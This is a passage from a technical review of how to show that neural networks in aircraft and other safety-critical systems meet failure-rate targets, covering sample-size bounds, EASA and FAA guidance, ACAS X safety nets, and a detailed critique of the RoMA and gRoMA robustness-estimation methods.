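For 95 percent confidence and a tolerance of ε, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5/ε^2 samples. Pai uses a stricter, two-sided version with a tolerance of 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding it. This requires 26,393 independent samples, which is manageable because the permitted error rate per image is high. For small error rates, Hoeffding's inequality requires far more samples than the 3/p rule for tests without a failure.

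| Error rate to show | Trials needed if none fails | Samples for a Hoeffding margin of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^-4 | 15,000 | 37 million |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 15 billion |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 1.5 × 10^14 |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 1.5 × 10^18 |

The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, so it has to allow for the large sampling noise of a network that is wrong half the time. Rare errors produce much less noise. A tester who sees one failure can still support an error bound of p with about 4.7/p trials, which is about 24,000 for Pai's budget of 2 × 10^-4. The 37 million figure therefore overstates how many trials that budget requires.

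Reusing the test set can also invalidate the result. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on it needs careful control. If a developer tests 100 networks and keeps the best, that network's score may be partly luck. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the developer then needs about 2.5 times as many samples for the same margin.

### Whether the samples represent operation

All these sample sizes assume independent samples, but video provides few of them. If the 12 images of one encounter provide no more information than a single image, Pai's 26,393 samples would require 26,393 separate encounters, or about 317,000 images. Encounters at the same airport on the same afternoon may not be independent either.

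The labels must have a lower error rate than the one under test. If annotators mislabel one image in 1,000, a perfect network appears to fail at a rate of 10^-3. It is more dangerous if the annotators overlook faded signs and the network learns to do the same, because the test will then count its misses as correct answers. For a bound of 10^-9, such shared mistakes would have to be rarer than one in a billion.

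The test data must also have the same distribution as the inputs in service. Developers describe the intended conditions in an operational design domain, which might specify the range of light, weather and taxiing speeds. Christensen and colleagues report that EASA, in its guidance, expects tests to cover every pair of parameters in this domain. These tests help to expose gaps, but they do not show how often each condition occurs. Suppose a network misses 1 percent of signs in rain and 0.01 percent in dry weather. If 1 percent of the test encounters are in rain, the network just meets the budget of 2 × 10^-4. At an airport where 20 percent of encounters are in rain, its failure rate is about 10 times as high, even though it is still within its operational design domain.

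Pai adds that the failure probability stays constant only while the input distribution does, so a new type of sign or a move to other airports can invalidate an old bound. According to Cima and colleagues, any performance guarantee requires checking that inputs fit the expected distribution. A monitor can reject images unlike those used in development, but it doesn't protect against the network misreading an image that looks ordinary.

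Simulated images raise the same difficulty as simulated flights. They have to match real ones in every feature that affects the network's answer, and developers generally don't know what all those features are. Tests on the computer used for training also aren't enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that developers train networks on powerful computers and then run them on avionics with less computing power, where small differences in computation can alter the results.

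Finally, the error rate per image has to be converted to a rate per hour. If any single error could cause a catastrophe, the limit per image would be as impractical as Butler and Finelli's limit per input. Combining images relaxes this requirement, but only to the extent that errors are independent. Pai's conversion also depends on an average of two signs per flight. An airline whose flights average ten signs would have five times as many missed signs per flight.

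### Relying on the rest of the system

Engineers can reduce the reliability required of the network by surrounding it with conventional software. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, do this with safety nets for simplified versions of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb, descend or turn. Its advice comes from a precomputed table that is too large for current avionics. A network can approximate the table in much less memory, but it gets some entries wrong.

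To build a safety net, the developers run every entry in the table through the network and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the computer checks the stored corrections first and uses the network only if none matches the situation. The networks reproduced 99.65 percent of the entries for horizontal maneuvers and 97.77 percent for vertical ones. With their corrections, the horizontal networks occupy 4.76 mebibytes and the vertical ones 222.83 mebibytes, compared with at least 4 gibibytes for a table-based ACAS X. The combined system makes no errors on about 2 million horizontal and 36 million vertical entries.

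The developers need no statistical bound here because they have tested every input that the network can receive. They could do this only because they already had a finite table of correct answers. The system is guaranteed to match the table, including any bad advice in it. Real positions and speeds vary continuously, and the system rounds them to the nearest entry, whereas the original implementations interpolate between entries. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for values between entries to future work. Their horizontal version also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. A grid covering the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion states in each part of the system, instead of 53,792.

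A camera-based network has no such table. Even at 100 by 100 pixels, there are 2^10,000 possible black-and-white images, far too many to check or store. Developers can instead add a backup to catch the network's mistakes. But as with several programs that vote, they can't simply multiply the two average failure rates if both systems tend to fail in the same situations. For example, a second camera that is generally reliable may still fail in the same fog as the first.

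A simple monitor with a high probability of perfection would avoid this difficulty, provided it can recognize a wrong answer. For example, it could detect a missed runway sign by comparing the airplane's GPS position with a map of restricted areas. The monitor, the map and the GPS receiver would then provide most of the protection, and the developer would have to show that they are reliable enough. This architecture can make a fallible network acceptable without showing that the network itself is any more reliable.

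### What regulators ask for

EASA asks for both numbers and development assurance. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02), extends development assurance to data and training under the name "learning assurance". Objective LM-04, as quoted by Christensen and colleagues, states that the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalization bounds", and LM-14 requires checking those bounds on test data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially exclude networks at Levels A and B and accept only those trained on labeled examples before deployment.

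EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment until August 12. The draft adds other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and operations that don't require a human to be present. Christensen and colleagues report that it keeps the requirement for generalization bounds but splits it into two objectives, one for setting a bound in advance and one for checking how well the trained model generalizes. They consider theoretical bounds still too loose to meet the first objective for large networks.

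The formal rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on November 10, 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Under EASA's terms of reference, this work is based on Issue 02, which calls for both kinds of evidence. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 EASA was moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation.

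The FAA has proceeded case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is at Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA did not relax its normal assurance requirements for the network. It has also told industry that it expects applicants to set requirements for a model's properties, including its expected error and the statistical confidence in its output, and to show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA therefore wants quantitative evidence as well as development assurance, but it is concerned that the joint industry standard now in preparation emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the finished system.

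That standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still a draft. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft also calls for a development assurance process combined with performance thresholds. It covers only networks trained offline on labeled examples, up to Level C. The committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed a target of December 31, 2026.

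EASA and the draft standard both stop at Level C, so neither requires an applicant to show a 10^-9 failure rate for a network. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a network meets the Level C target of 10^-5 per flight hour takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each could accumulate in a year.

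## Estimating failure probability from slightly changed inputs

Counting failures is a slow way to show a rate of 10^-9 because almost every trial succeeds and reveals little. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), written with certification in mind and citing the 10^-9 target for aircraft, proposes a method that gets more information from each trial by recording how close a neural network came to failing. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators use this method to certify high-risk AI systems of all kinds. There appears to be no published critique of that proposal, so the objections here are original analysis unless a source is named.

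### How RoMA works

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) measures local robustness, or how rarely slight changes to a given input make a network's answer wrong. It works on classifiers, which give each possible label a confidence score and choose the label with the highest score. The papers use the same Greek letters for different things, so let r be the largest change allowed to any pixel, and c the confidence above which a wrong answer counts as a failure. Levy and Katz ignore wrong answers below c because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is low.

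1. Take one image and make, say, 1,000 copies, changing each pixel at random by no more than r.
2. Run the copies through the network. For each, record the highest confidence given to any label other than the one the network chose for the original image.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson-Darling test. If they don't, apply a Box-Cox transformation, which raises every score to a power chosen to make the distribution more normal, and test again. If the scores fail again, stop without a result.
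4. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores, and read the chance of a score above c off the normal curve.

The last step gives

failure probability ≈ 1 - Φ((c - μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. If the scores were transformed, c has to be transformed too.

Levy and Katz tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. For one image, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. With c at 0.6, the threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of about 4 percent. For another image, after the scores were transformed, the threshold was 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives about one failure in 10,000. Fewer than 13 percent of the 10,000 test images produced normally distributed scores without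 a transformation. With the transformation, RoMA returned a result in 82 percent of cases in one experiment and 90 percent in another.

### From one image to a whole category

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extended the method to all images of one kind, such as airplanes. The tool samples images from the category, discards any that the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that this average differs from the true one by more than a given amount. In a test with 100 images per category, the average robustness ranged from 99.52 percent for cats and ships to 99.91 percent for airplanes. For every category, the calculated chance of an error above 5 percentage points was less than 0.16 percent.

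Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that every score must fall within. Robustness scores are probabilities, so the safe limits are 0 and 1. With those limits and 100 images, the inequality shows only that the chance of the average being more than 5 percentage points too high is at most 61 percent. Levy and colleagues obtained their much smaller figure by assuming that the scores are normally distributed and setting the limits five standard deviations either side of the mean.

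Levy and Katz's earlier results, for a different network, suggest that this is unsafe. Their truck images had a mean score of 99.39 percent and a standard deviation of 4.26 points, which would put the lower limit at about 78 percent. But no score can exceed 100 percent, so a spread that wide must come from a few very low scores, at least one of them below 70 percent.

### The certification proposal

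Levy and Perl divide certification into two stages. First, a public authority sets a maximum acceptable failure probability and describes the inputs for which it must hold, including expected changes such as sensor noise. The developer or an outside assessor then uses RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure probability. The system passes if the bound does not exceed that maximum, and needs a new certificate after any material update. The assessor only has to run the system, so the developer can keep its weights secret.

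The case study is an automatic emergency braking system for cars that must detect pedestrians. Levy and Perl take 10^-9 per operating hour from aviation and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and thermal noise in the sensor:

w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + w3 × p3 ≤ 10^-9.

Each p is the probability of failure under one of these conditions, and each w reflects how often that condition occurs. Thermal noise is always present, so its weight is 1. The example has no other numbers. Levy and Perl do not report a sample size or a measured failure probability, and they leave certification of a real braking system to future work.

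The formula also mixes units. RoMA estimates the probability of misreading one image, but the limit is per hour. The thermal noise term has a weight of 1, which would be right only if the per-image and hourly probabilities were equal, and a camera that takes 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour. As in Pai's taxiing example, the conversion depends on how often the relevant objects appear and how the system combines its images, and RoMA doesn't measure either.

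Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples a 10^-9 claim needs at 99 percent confidence. They don't give the number, which is about 2.3 × 10^18 images if scores can range from 0 to 1. RoMA reduces the number of changed copies needed for each image, but not the number of images.

### Agreement with exact counts

Formal verification is the main alternative to sampling. A program tries to prove that no input in a stated region can produce a forbidden output, and returns a counterexample if there is one. A proof covers every input in the region without statistical assumptions. However, the program needs the network's weights, and its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons.

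An ordinary verifier gives only a yes or no answer. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses one to measure how much of a region is unsafe. Its Exact Count algorithm uses the verifier to check whether the region is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the region is mixed, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the check on each half. The unsafe pieces' combined share of the region is the exact violation rate, but the many calls to the verifier make this even slower than ordinary verification.

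RoMA took less than 16 minutes on each of the 300-neuron networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) reports that Exact Count had not finished on any of five ACAS Xu networks after 24 hours, so the study had no exact counts to compare with RoMA's estimates for them. RoMA came within 1 percentage point of exact counts on six much smaller artificial networks with two or five inputs. Levy and Perl cite this study but mistakenly report that agreement for networks such as those for ACAS Xu.

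The ACAS Xu results have some indirect support. RoMA's estimated violation rates for the five networks range from 0.8 to 2.8 percent, and all five fall within the 99 percent confidence intervals that Marzari and colleagues had calculated with an approximate method. Those intervals are 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide.

None of this tests RoMA at low failure rates. The six artificial networks had exact violation rates between 10.6 and 95.4 percent. At such rates a tester doesn't need a normal curve, because counting the failures in 10,000 random inputs would typically give an estimate within half a percentage point. At 10^-9, an error of 1 percentage point is 10 million times the target. A method that always reported zero failures would also be within 1 point for any network that fails less than 1 percent of the time.

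The same problem appears in one of Levy and colleagues' experiments with text, which introduced typing errors into sentences that a language model had to classify as positive or negative. The confidence scores were not normally distributed, even after transformation, but RoMA's estimate of 94.44 percent robustness was close to the exact figure of 94.61 percent. Levy and Perl find this encouraging, but accept that it can't support a formal guarantee. If RoMA is accurate at a 5 percent failure rate even when its main assumption is false, its accuracy at such rates is no evidence that the assumption is true.

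### Six standard deviations out

On a normal curve, a probability of 10^-9 corresponds to about six standard deviations above the mean. Of 1,000 samples, only about one will be more than three standard deviations above it. Beyond that, RoMA has no data and assumes that the distribution still follows the normal curve.

Even if the scores are normal, their mean and standard deviation are estimated from a limited sample, and small errors in either can greatly change the estimated probability this far into the tail. If the true failure probability is 10^-9, an estimate from 1,000 samples could easily be anywhere from 2 × 10^-10 to 5 × 10^-9, though more samples would narrow this range. RoMA reports a single value with no margin for this error, and Hoeffding's inequality, as gRoMA applies it, accounts only for the choice of images.

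A wrong assumption about the tail is much more serious. Suppose one random change in 1,000 disturbs a feature that the network relies on, and that scores after such a change have the same mean but are spread three times as widely. Scores after the other 999 changes follow the normal curve.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Probability of a higher score, normal curve | Probability with one score in 1,000 spread more widely |
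|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.0228 | 0.0230 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.00151 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10^-5 | 1.2 × 10^-4 |
| 6 | 1.0 × 10^-9 | 2.3 × 10^-5 |

The two distributions are almost identical over the range that 1,000 samples cover, but at six standard deviations the second gives a failure probability 23,000 times as high. The Anderson-Darling test would be unlikely to tell them apart, since a sample of 1,000 contains only one of the more widely spread scores on average and has a 37 percent chance of containing none. The normal curve can also overestimate the failure probability, because confidence cannot exceed 1 and the true tail may therefore be thinner. Checking the tail by sampling would take the billions of trials that RoMA was supposed to avoid.

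*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), which Perl co-wrote before this proposal, makes the closest published objection. It argues that tests can predict future behavior only with the help of a causal theory. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds because, by the laws of physics, the forces will be smaller. The paper sees no comparable theory for deep learning. Its general claim is too strong, since tests on a random sample of operating conditions can support a bound on the failure probability without any theory of what causes the failures. But it is a good objection to RoMA's tail estimate. Unlike the crash test, which is used to draw conclusions about milder cases, RoMA extrapolates from common, mild disturbances to rare, severe ones, with no theory of why the scores should stay normally distributed that far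 out.

### Failures that local robustness leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of local robustness would cover only some of a network's failures. The network in the gRoMA experiment misclassified 6.3 percent of its unaltered test images. gRoMA excludes such images, so every category could still score above 99.5 percent. The original RoMA counts a network as perfectly robust if it misclassifies a stop sign and gives the same wrong answer after every change to the image.

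RoMA also gives no score for images that fail the normality test. Levy and Katz suggest that a tester can sometimes get around this by taking more samples or evaluating other images. Evaluating other images is risky because, if the scores are least normal where the network is least reliable, leaving out the images that failed makes the average look better than it should.

The random changes may not resemble real ones. Levy and Katz give a scratched lens as an example of a natural disturbance, but a scratch changes a few pixels a lot, while their experiments changed every pixel a little. Testers can simulate scratches instead, provided the simulation is realistic. The estimate excludes conditions outside the certified domain. For those, Levy and Perl propose a monitor that detects the shift and switches the system to a safe fallback.

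### Aviation as a precedent

Levy and Perl present aviation as proof that verifiable numerical thresholds are possible for highly complex systems. Their example is flight control, which must have a failure probability of no more than 10^-9 per hour under ARP 4754, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems. But that limit applies to the failure condition, not to the software, so the precedent includes no program shown to meet it. Levy and Perl also cite Rushby for the absence of crashes caused by certified software, though he doubts that this record demonstrates a failure rate that low.

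Levy and Katz compare networks with jet engines, whose manufacturers calculate a mean time between failures and use it in the safety analysis. But a network's mistakes are closer to development errors than to random failures, because every copy has the same weights and will misread the same images. If one mistake could cause a catastrophe, the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures would rule out the design regardless of its certificate.

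The precedent does support the first stage of the proposal, since aviation authorities chose a tolerable accident rate and published it. It's reasonable to ask regulators in other fields to do the same.

Levy and Perl acknowledge many weaknesses of the second stage. They describe RoMA and gRoMA as academic tools that industry has not adopted, and warn that a badly chosen input domain would make a certificate misleading. They also note that random sampling can miss a narrow region of dangerous inputs, so an unsafe system could receive a certificate. If the scores aren't normally distributed, they recommend either testing every input, which is rarely possible, or choosing a narrower domain. For text, this could mean replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors, since the scores were then normal for 75 to 82 percent of sentences, but the certificate would no longer cover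 typing errors, which users will still make.

Their best reply is that the alternative is worse. Under the EU's AI Act, they argue, developers largely certify their own systems with process documents that contain no claim a test could refute. Someone else can check a certificate that states a failure probability and an input domain. This argument is strong for a limit of 10^-3, because a second tester could run several thousand fresh inputs and count the failures. It is weaker at 10^-9, because the second tester would have to extrapolate from the same kind of sample and would probably reach the same answer even if the tail assumption were wrong.
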